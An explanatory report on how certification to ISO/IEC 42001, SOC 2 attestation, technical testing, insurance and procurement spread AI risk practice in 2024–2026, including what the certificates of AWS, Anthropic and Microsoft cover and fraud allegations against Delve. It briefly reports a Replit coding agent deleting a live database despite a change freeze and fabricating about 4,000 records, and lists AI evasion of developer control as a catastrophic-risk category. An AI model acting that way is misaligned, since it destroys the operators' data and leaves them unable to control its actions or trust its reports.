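# AI risk practice through standards, audits, insurance and procurement, 2024–2026

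## Four commercial routes to AI safety practice

AI risk practice is the work an organisation does to find, reduce and document the harm its AI systems could cause. Governments can require this work by law, but customers, insurers and auditors can also bring it about through ordinary business. For example, a buyer may refuse to sign without a certificate, or an insurer may ask for test results before offering cover. Between 2024 and 2026, some risk practice spread this way, while the US federal government and, to a lesser degree, the European Union dropped measures that would have pushed companies in the same direction.

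### The political support that fell away in 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda revoked together, and makes no argument about AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the centre to help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre's tasks still include evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity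 and chemical-weapons risks, but developers can decline to take part.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to strengthen the procedural position of people who sue over harm from AI. It approved the directive's withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made this official in October. The Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. American pressure may have played a part, since the withdrawal was announced just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a Paris summit, but the proposal was already in trouble, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file supports this view, as the Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal matters particularly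 for insurance, because a company that victims cannot easily sue has less reason to buy liability cover.

### Who pays whom

A bank that wants an AI agent (a system that takes actions with tools, under limited human supervision) to answer its customers and issue small refunds might buy one from a software vendor. The vendor doesn't train a large model itself. It builds the agent on a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, and pays that developer for use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, calls the bank the deployer, the vendor the downstream developer and the frontier developer the foundation model provider. Evidence about risk has to pass in the opposite direction to the payments, from the frontier developer to the vendor to the bank, and there are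 four main commercial routes for it.

In certification, a vendor pays a certification body to examine it against a published standard. If the vendor passes, it receives a certificate that it can show to every customer. For AI, the obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certifier's income comes from the company it examines, a weakness that accreditation is partly meant to address. A national body, in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), assesses whether the certifier is competent and impartial. A firm can also sell certificates without accreditation, but then customers have only that firm's word that the vendor meets the standard.

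Assurance is the wider term. It covers any independent examination that gives other people a justified degree of confidence in a claim, and certification is one kind of it. A vendor might instead hire a security company to attack the agent and write up what it found, or the bank might commission its own test before launch. Such work usually ends in a report with findings, with no pass mark, and somebody at the bank has to be able to read it. By some estimates more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK alone, according to Trout and colleagues, and few if any hold a UKAS "certification". (Strictly, the word should be accreditation. That specialists in the field swap the terms is a good reason to ask a seller exactly which one it means.)

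Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the video-call company Zoom as a case where paid assurance worked. After users and investors grew alarmed about its security, Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine its systems and then strengthened its encryption. The example is fair but limited, because public embarrassment came first and security firms already knew how to look for flaws of that kind.

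The bank can also pay a premium to an insurer, which then pays covered losses up to a limit. The vendor may buy its own policy, since a customer could sue either company. The insurer first decides whether to take the risk, on what conditions and at what price, a process called underwriting. Trout and colleagues see a better incentive here than in assurance, because an insurer loses money when it misses a fault, while an assurance firm loses reputation. They expect insurers to look for good practice and to use assurance firms to screen out careless applicants. The argument is reasonable, but the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if others accept it.

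A premium can also fall for reasons that have little to do with safety. Tomei and colleagues report that when insurers raised prices for commercial property in disaster-prone areas, owners put on new roofs, which reduced damage. Owners also accepted higher deductibles, the part of each loss that they bear themselves. A higher deductible lowers the premium without making the building safer. Insurers can also stop offering coverage. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for government policy to help build the missing market.

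The last route is procurement. The bank pays the vendor on certain conditions, such as a certificate, test results, notice of incidents or a right to inspect. Because the buyer chooses what evidence counts, procurement can bring the other three routes into use. Very large buyers can change practice across whole industries. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the US Department of Defense, which sets three levels of cybersecurity requirement for its contractors and makes verification compulsory. A single bank has far less bargaining power, especially with a frontier developer with which it may have no contract. Its vendor may not have much either, because three model providers supply over 80 per cent of deployments by Trout and colleagues' count.

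Tomei and colleagues also count four market mechanisms, but they treat auditing and certification as one and add due diligence, the checks investors make before putting money into a company. Those checks may well influence the vendor or the frontier developer, but they give the bank nothing it can ask for when it buys.

### Two kinds of harm, and three meanings of "catastrophe"

Most of what can go wrong at the bank is ordinary reliability risk, meaning frequent, bounded harm from AI in use, such as wrong answers, leaked data, biased decisions or unauthorised refunds. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and fabricated about 4,000 records. Trout and colleagues list both cases, and either could happen at a bank. Bounded harm can still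 be serious. Trout and colleagues note that by 2025 lawsuits over AI systems included claims for wrongful death.

Frontier catastrophic risk is rare harm on a very large scale from the most capable models, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or an AI system that escapes human control. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, supplies a legal threshold. "Catastrophic risk" there means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will play a material part in a single incident that either kills or badly injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model in one of these kinds of conduct:

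- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of control by its developer or user.

The law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, and lawful federal government activity. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law focuses on catastrophic risk, not on bias, misinformation or privacy.

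An event must meet both halves of the test. If the bank's agent wrongly paid $600 to each of two million customers in one night, the bank would lose $1.2 billion, which is over the money threshold. But the event would probably not meet the definition, because an innocent software error is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. If the agent caused the same loss by carrying out a cyberattack with nobody supervising it, the event probably would.

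Insurers use "catastrophe" differently, to mean any rare, severe loss of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whatever its cause. Trout and colleagues reserve "societal-scale risk" for losses above about $50 billion, such as widespread infrastructure collapse or a mass-casualty attack, where private insurers could carry only part of the cost. They warn that many people in AI policy say "catastrophic" when they mean this upper class. California's $1 billion threshold falls between the two insurance figures. If a fault in the frontier developer's model stopped customer-service agents at several hundred banks and cost their insurers $400 million, an insurer would call that a catastrophe even if nobody was hurt, but California's legislature would not. "AI catastrophe" in a policy or a sales document may therefore have nothing to do with weapons or loss of control, and readers need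 to check the sum and the cause to know what it means.

### Why buyers pay to reduce one kind of harm more readily

Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula to show how risk enters a business decision:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is what an investment is worth to a company after a deduction for risk. E(X) is the return the company expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how far it may stray from what is expected), and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty.

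In an invented example, the bank expects the agent to bring in $10 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and λ is 0.5. The risk-adjusted value is 10 − 0.5 × 8, or $6 million. If the bank insists on tests and a certificate, which cost it $0.5 million and reduce the standard deviation to $4 million, the value rises to 9.5 − 0.5 × 4, or $7.5 million. The bank gains $1.5 million, so it has a reason to ask for them even if no regulator requires it. If enthusiasm for AI pushes λ towards zero, as Tomei and colleagues think happens in a boom, the gain disappears and the bank stops asking.

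Suppose the model underneath the agent could also help a stranger make a pathogen. The bank's calculation would not change, because E(X) counts only the bank's own returns unless somebody deliberately adds harm to outsiders. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, says it is uncertain whether insurers, investors and business customers will create enough demand for them. It recommends that governments require the audits in procurement, but that would miss any developer that does not sell to governments. A direct legal duty would guard against unpriced harm to outsiders, though according to the proposal such a duty could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety.

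Frontier developers have some financial incentive of their own to prevent a disaster, since one traced to a developer's model could ruin it. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage every frontier developer at once. The formula cannot show how much that fear counts in practice against the pressure to release the next model. California law adds a little more pressure toward safety. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their approach to industry standards and to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, though the provision does not itself require an audit.

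### Five questions for any piece of evidence

A bank's risk officer may end up with a certificate, a test report, an insurance policy and a signed contract, all about "AI risk". The same five questions apply to each.

1. Who demands it? The vendor will go to some trouble for the bank because it wants the sale. The frontier developer has many vendors to sell to, and a demand from one bank reaches it faintly or not at all.
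2. What does the checker examine: an organisation, a product, a model or a contract? A vendor can hold all its policy reviews on time and still ship an agent that gives away money. Tests of that agent, in turn, leave open what the underlying model would do for a different user with different instructions.
3. Who checks? It helps to know who pays the checker, whether anyone has accredited it, and whether it loses money if it is wrong.
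4. What happens on failure? A certifier can withdraw a certificate, an insurer can refuse a claim or exclude the risk next year, and a buyer can stop paying. After a bad private report there may be no consequence, since the vendor can put it in a drawer and hire another firm.
5. Which harms are in scope? The answer is in the certificate's scope statement, the policy's exclusions or the list of tests. Sampling sets a limit too. If a tester runs 1,000 typical customer conversations and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is useful to know about refunds. A failure that turns up once in ten million conversations would almost certainly not have appeared, and if nobody asked the model about pathogens, the test is no evidence about them at all.

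## Certifying an organisation to ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose the vendor of the bank's refund agent shows the bank a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this management-system standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews, but sets no level of safety for any product. The standard, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services. ISO doesn't certify organisations itself, so the vendor hires a certification body to do it.

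### Seven clauses and 38 controls

Clauses 1 to 3 of the standard give its purpose, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10: context (including scope), leadership, planning, support (staff, skills and documents), operation, performance evaluation and improvement. ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) have the same structure, so a company already certified to either can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI.

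Annex A lists controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. ISO/IEC notes that a control may not always have its intended effect. Annex B gives guidance on each control, and Annexes C and D give background on risk sources and use in different sectors. The contents list in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), an identical national edition of the standard, shows 38 controls in nine groups. Mohandas gives the same total in a guide to Annex A.

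| Group | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | Writing and reviewing an AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a way for staff to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and people |
| A.5 Assessing impacts | 4 | Effects on individuals; effects on society |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation; event logs |
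| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | Data quality; where the data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation; communication of incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Oversight of suppliers |

None of the titles mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A company could cover these risks under societal impacts or under verification and validation, but it would have to choose to.

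### From scope to statement of applicability

The vendor starts by setting the scope of its management system. It identifies the laws, contracts and market pressures that affect its AI work, and decides its role for each system, such as developer, provider or user. It also identifies who places requirements on it and chooses which of those requirements the management system will address. It then documents the scope, which can cover a single division. In that case, "top management" means whoever runs that division, so the division can meet the leadership requirements without involving the group's chief executive.

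Management then adopts an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", and assigns someone to report on how the management system performs.

For the risk assessment, the vendor writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, since the standard sets no threshold. The assessment method must give consistent and comparable results when the vendor repeats it. For each risk, the vendor estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges the realistic likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria.

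In an invented example, the refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and wrongly pays a refund in 2 of every 1,000, at an average of $40. That makes 200 wrong refunds and a loss of $8,000 a month. If the vendor's criteria allow monthly losses of up to $10,000, it can accept the risk. A competitor with a limit of $1,000 would have to address the same loss, but both companies can be certified.

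The impact assessment is a separate process that concentrates on people outside the company. The vendor must assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The refund agent, for example, might wrongly refuse a customer, or a fraudster might learn how to talk it into paying. For a frontier developer, foreseeable misuse would surely include a user asking the model for help with a pathogen. An auditor therefore has grounds to ask about catastrophic harm, though the clause doesn't specify how much of it the developer should tolerate. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42005 of 2025, gives guidance on carrying out these assessments, according to the German certification body DQS.

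Next the vendor decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It compares those controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any. It can add controls of its own and leave out any in the annex that it doesn't need.

The result is the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The vendor can exclude a control because its risk assessment found it unnecessary or because no outside rule requires it. A vendor that trains no models might reasonably exclude some of the data controls, but one running an agent that moves money would need a strong justification for excluding event logs. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

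A buyer learns far more from this statement than from the certificate. But the vendor only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so the bank may need to insist on seeing the statement before signing.

### Internal audit, two stages and a three-year cycle

Before the certifier's audit, the vendor audits itself or pays an outside party to do so. Management reviews the results, and the vendor must correct any failure it finds and remove the cause.

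The outside audit has two stages. Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, which sells this certification, describes stage 1 as a readiness check. Its auditors read the documents, look at the scope and management's commitment, review the initial design of the controls and discuss any gaps. In stage 2 they examine whether the vendor has put the system into practice, whether it is effective and whether it conforms to the standard. ISO/IEC defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so the auditor measures the vendor largely against the vendor's own plan.

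NSAI bases the length of the audit on the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it by a percentage for factors such as system complexity, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. Headcount is a sensible starting point for a bank or a software vendor, but it suits frontier catastrophic risk less well. A team of 12 training a dangerous model would start with a shorter audit than 400 people maintaining chatbots, and the adjustments would have to make up the difference.

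If the certifier is satisfied, it grants the certificate. It then conducts a surveillance audit, typically once a year, and a full recertification every three years. In between, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

Press reports sometimes confuse recertification with surveillance audits. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, was first certified in March 2025 and audited again in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* describes it as "recertified" in 2026, while Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls the same event a surveillance audit. The second description is more likely to be right, because certification runs on a three-year cycle.

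### Rules for certifiers, and who checks them

Certifiers of all management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added rules for certifying AI management systems in ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*.

Some of the new rules protect impartiality. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or an "assessment". Auditors may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. The certifier also may not outsource the certification work.

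The rules also require each auditor to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. An auditor must also have spent ten days auditing management systems, or completed three such audits, within the past five years. A team leader must normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had done so when the rules came out, three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

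These requirements look adequate for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but one year of AI experience is little preparation for judging whether a frontier developer's tests would reveal that a model can help build a weapon. The audit team as a whole must cover the client's technical areas, so a certifier could add a specialist. ISO/IEC's examples of such areas include image recognition, fraud detection and healthcare, but not dangerous capabilities.

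The rule on confidential records matters more for frontier developers. Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier about any records it won't show, which might include source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

Certifiers must also carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This slightly narrows the gap in incentives that Trout and colleagues see between insurers and assurance firms. The insurance covers damage from breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC states that it isn't product liability cover, so if the refund agent empties an account, the bank can't treat the certifier as a second insurer.

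Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is an American counterpart of Britain's UKAS. DQS noted in June 2026 that accreditation arrangements for this standard were still being developed. Some certifiers keep a public register, such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, where a buyer can at least check that a certificate exists.

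### What the certificates of three AI companies cover

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 and says it was the first major cloud provider to announce one. On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate issued by the American firm Schellman under ANAB accreditation. Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in March 2025, and on 17 July Microsoft (2025) announced certification of Security Copilot and of Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for supplying models to developers. The certifier Mastermind issued the Copilot certificate and, according to Microsoft, is accredited by the International Accreditation Service.

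The first three certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, so their accreditation must have rested on the general standard and whatever interim criteria the accreditors had adopted. A buyer should ask whether a later audit has applied ISO/IEC 42006, though the earlier basis doesn't make the certificates unsound.

A certificate's scope line determines what it covers. The certificate that A-LIGN (2025) issued to the software company Automation Anywhere covers AI-based products, platforms and solutions "delivered to" the company's customers, and names both the company's own models and outside models it reaches through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Under that wording, an AI tool used only by the company's own staff would fall outside the scope. The certificate also refers to a statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certificate to identify the version of that statement it is based on, and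 to carry a notice that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products.

AWS gives the clearest public list of the three companies. In its November 2024 announcement, AWS named four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon, Anthropic and others;
- Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant;
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents;
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

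The table applies that list to the activities that matter for the two kinds of harm.

| Activity | Inside or outside the published list? |
|---|---|
| Running the four named services | Inside |
| Overseeing the companies that supply models to Bedrock | Probably inside, through the supplier controls, unless the statement of applicability excludes them |
| Training Amazon's own models | Not named; the certificate or the statement of applicability would have to include it |
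| Training Anthropic's Claude models, which Bedrock also offers | Outside, because another company does it |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Not named; inside only if AWS's risk assessment calls for it in a named service |
| AWS employees' use of AI, including unreleased models | Not named, and not a customer service |
| An agent that a customer builds on Bedrock | Outside; the customer needs evidence of its own |

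AWS refers customers to the certificate for the list of services in scope, so a current copy may include more than the four. But a longer list wouldn't necessarily settle the question of training or testing.

Microsoft also has its products certified individually. By the time of the 2026 Copilot audit, the number of certified products had grown to eight, including GitHub Copilot and a healthcare assistant, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* on the Polish site CentrumXP. Collab365 points out that the Copilot certificate doesn't cover a customer's own content, permissions or agents. For example, it doesn't protect a company that has given half its staff access to the payroll folder from Copilot finding those files for them.

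Of the three, only Anthropic is chiefly a frontier developer, and its announcement gives the least detail about scope. It mentions policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, and testing and monitoring to check that the systems behave as intended. It names no product or model, and doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes the certification as building on its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risk, but doesn't claim that Schellman audited the policy.

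An Anthropic help page lists the certificate in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and sends users of consumer products to a separate article. This suggests that commercial services are in scope but doesn't define the boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry registry, gives no scope. Its date, 21 October 2025, is that of the registry entry, nine months after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic keeps the certificate itself in its online Trust Center, where a buyer needs to check the scope line.

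The bank could hold three genuine certificates, one each from its vendor, AWS and Anthropic. If all three covered only services for customers, none would cover the frontier developer's work of testing whether its models could help with weapons or escape human control. The bank can check this only by reading each certificate's scope line and the statement of applicability behind it.

### How many organisations hold a certificate

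About 350 organisations worldwide held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by mid-2026, according to NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). NovelVista sells courses for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, so it has a reason to promote the standard, and it took the figure from unnamed "industry compilations". It acknowledges that the figure isn't official and that no consolidated global register exists. ISO's regular survey of its management-system standards counts only accredited certificates, whereas the compilations may include unaccredited ones.

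The true figure could be higher or lower. A count based on company announcements would miss organisations that never announced their certification, and might include others whose certificates have lapsed. Even an exact count would not show how much each organisation had certified, which could be one chatbot or everything it does.

Taken at face value, 350 is a small number after two and a half years. But some very large suppliers are certified, and thousands of customers may keep a single Microsoft or AWS certificate in their purchasing files.

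### A certificate without a safety floor

The main objection to certification is that the certified organisation writes its own risk criteria. Two vendors with the same agent and the same error rate can set different limits and both pass, so the certificate guarantees no minimum level of safety. The problem is worse for frontier catastrophic risk, where most of the harm would fall on outsiders. A developer could judge the risk of its model helping a terrorist "acceptable", document the judgement properly and have a manager sign it. As long as the process met the standard, an auditor would have little basis for refusing a certificate.

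Defenders reply that, before certification, possibly nobody at the vendor had the job of deciding how many wrong refunds were too many. Once the vendor is certified, a named person has accepted a stated risk, and the bank can ask to see the record. An outside auditor checks every year that the vendor still does what it wrote down. The standard also requires the assessment to cover harm to individuals and societies, so a company that considered only its own losses would not conform.

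Published audit results do little to decide between the two sides. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Copilot's 2026 audit was its second in a row with no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement. CentrumXP reports that over the same year Copilot went from relying mainly on one family of models to running on several. An exceptionally well-run system might go through such a change without any remarks from an auditor, but an undemanding audit would produce the same result. Customers can't tell which it was without the detailed report. Microsoft makes an audit report available on its Service Trust Portal.

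The reply is fairly strong for ordinary reliability risk. Wrong refunds happen often enough to count, so a buyer can compare the vendor's limit with its record and switch vendors. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record to compare, so the value of the review depends almost entirely on whether the developer chose strict criteria.

Laws and contracts can give the standard a firmer minimum by supplying limits it lacks, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. An auditor can ask a large frontier developer, for example, how its management system deals with its duties under California's Senate Bill 53, and a customer can add limits in a contract. If a government withdraws a rule, however, the certificate no longer covers that requirement, even though its wording stays the same.

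### Why the certificate does not prove conformity with the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't formally equivalent to compliance with the EU AI Act, according to DQS, which sells the certification, though vendors sometimes present it as a sign that they comply. The Act requires the provider of each high-risk AI system to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and then to put the CE mark on it. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines the organisation instead, and the certificate must carry a notice that it doesn't authorise product labels.

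The Act also limits the freedom that ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A provider of a high-risk system must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level, and a regulator can disagree with its judgement. A vendor can accept $8,000 of wrong refunds a month as a business decision, but it can't decide in the same way how much discrimination to tolerate in a system that determines who gets a loan.

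Harmonised standards are the usual link between standards and EU law. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

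ISO/IEC 42001 does not yet give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is considering whether to adopt it as a European standard, and on 20 November 2025 sent the draft out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. CEN's catalogue entry, *Information technology*, lists the draft as unpublished, with a publication date of 11 January 2028. The draft reproduces the 2023 international text, which ISO and IEC wrote for organisations worldwide rather than to match the Act's requirements. Even if CEN adopts it, the standard will give no presumption of conformity unless the Commission also publishes its reference in the Official Journal. DQS nevertheless considers the certificate a useful foundation for meeting the Act's expectations on risk management, transparency and human oversight. A vendor with working risk assessments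 and event logs has less left to build, but it still has to demonstrate conformity for each high-risk system.

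## Choosing and judging an AI auditor

Besides seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the vendor of the bank's refund agent could pay an accounting firm to report on its controls or a laboratory to test the agent itself. These examinations collect different evidence and reach different kinds of conclusions, so the bank needs to know which kind was done before it can judge the firm that did it.

### The firms that sell AI audits

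Certification bodies could easily start auditing AI management because they already audited companies against ISO standards for quality and information security. Schellman had certified Anthropic by January 2025. DQS (2026) announced on 26 February 2026 that ANAB had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, though it had worked with the standard since its release. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), a July notice from the French testing and certification group, names the Italian body Accredia as its accreditor but gives no start date. BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026) announces a March certificate for the Saudi national standards body, which uses AI to help validate laboratory data. BSI is both Britain's national standards body and a commercial certifier. Norway's DNV and Germany's TÜV companies are also long-established certifiers.

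Accreditation covers one standard at a time, so a firm that has done accredited quality audits for decades may have no accreditation for AI. In September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

In the United States, only certified public accountants (CPAs) may sign a SOC 2 report, the usual evidence of a software company's security. The "Big Four" accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, do this work and also have large consulting arms that advise clients on AI. Smaller accounting firms compete with them and with the certifiers. The American firm Sensiba, for example, sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits alongside SOC 2 work.

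The UK government counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value the firms add to the economy) in 2024. It expects gross value added to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. The bank has fewer than 524 auditors to choose from, because the government describes independent third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market.

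### Three engagements and two levels of assurance

| Engagement | Evidence | Conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system audit | Policies, risk records, interviews, samples of internal reviews | The system conforms to the standard | How well any product works |
| Attestation, limited assurance | Mostly questions to staff and comparisons of figures | Nothing suggests that management's claim is materially wrong | Errors that only detailed testing would find |
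| Attestation, reasonable assurance (includes SOC 2) | Inspected records, samples, repeated checks | The claim is right in all material respects | Anything outside the claim, the scope or the period |
| Technical testing | The system's outputs, and sometimes its data and inner workings | Measured results under stated conditions | Untested uses, later versions, the company's management |

In an attestation, management makes a claim and an accountant gives an opinion on it. The vendor might claim that a second engineer reviewed every change to the refund agent between January and June. For reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence, the accountant would pick some changes, inspect the approval records and perhaps repeat the check. The accountant would then state whether the claim is right in all material respects, meaning that it has no errors large enough to affect a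 reader's decision. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and states only whether anything came to their attention to suggest the claim is wrong. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage of confidence.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, which always cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company describes its system and lists its controls, while the auditor gives the opinion and reports the tests and their results.

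A SOC 2 report isn't a certification, as an AICPA vice-president explains in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. The security criteria cover matters such as passwords and access. The processing integrity criteria are closer to the bank's worry about wrong refunds, but the bank has to check whether the report includes them. For a frontier developer, a SOC 2 report could cover who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. That matters for catastrophic risk because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The report would still contain no opinion on what the model can do.

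Technical testing examines the product directly. BSI, for example, sells assessments of algorithms, models and datasets, and uses the standard ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias. How much a tester can find depends on their access. The UK government describes a range from documents alone to "white box" access to the system's inner workings. A tester who sees only the refund agent's replies can count wrong refunds, but can't trace them to a fault in the training data.

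Companies hesitate to give auditors more access because they fear losing trade secrets or exposing their systems to attack. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an outsider can test a model without the developer handing it over. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, the February results don't cover the product it now sells. For the refund agent, the bank would probably learn most from a technical test and a Type II report on how the vendor controls changes.

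### What a sample of 25 can miss

Auditors rarely inspect every record. Suppose the vendor made 2,000 changes to its models in a year and 1 per cent of them, or 20, skipped the required review. The auditor picks 25 changes at random. Each pick has about a 99 per cent chance of being a properly reviewed change, so the chance that all 25 are is:

0.99^25 ≈ 0.78

A sample of 25 misses all 20 about 78 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to check about 280 changes to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Even if a sample of 25 is clean, the vendor could be skipping review on as many as 11 per cent of its changes, at 95 per cent confidence.

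The sample is much less likely to include a single serious lapse. If one of the 2,000 changes removed the agent's refund limit without review, the chance of it being in the sample would be 1.25 per cent.

Software can often do better than sampling. If the vendor logs every change and approval, the auditor can compare the two lists in full and find all 20 changes that lack an approval. Even comparing the totals, 2,000 changes against 1,980 approvals, would show that something was wrong, and a limited-assurance engagement might use that kind of check. The supposedly weaker engagement could then catch what the stronger one missed, so the bank should ask how the auditor tested a control as well as which level of assurance it gave. The comparison relies on a complete log, and an engineer who changes the model outside the normal system leaves no entry in either list.

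### The allegations against Delve

Software that collects audit evidence also has risks. Delve, which two MIT dropouts founded in 2023 to sell such software, has been accused of fraud. The company reached a $300 million valuation with backing from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

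In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer of Delve, accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions for them in a piece titled *Delve*. The evidence was a leaked set of 575 report files, 494 of them SOC 2 reports. Of those, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. All 259 Type II reports contained the same tests and concluded that the client had not suffered a security incident, significantly changed its key staff or lost a customer during the audit period. The sentence about incidents was missing the same verb in all of them. Some drafts included the auditor's verdict before the client had described its system.

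Similar wording alone proves little. Delve says policy templates are standard on every compliance platform, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked files as drafts, which an auditor could in principle have rewritten. It is harder to explain results showing no significant staff change at any of 259 clients during their audit periods. If each client had only a 5 per cent chance of such a change, the chance that none had one would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million.

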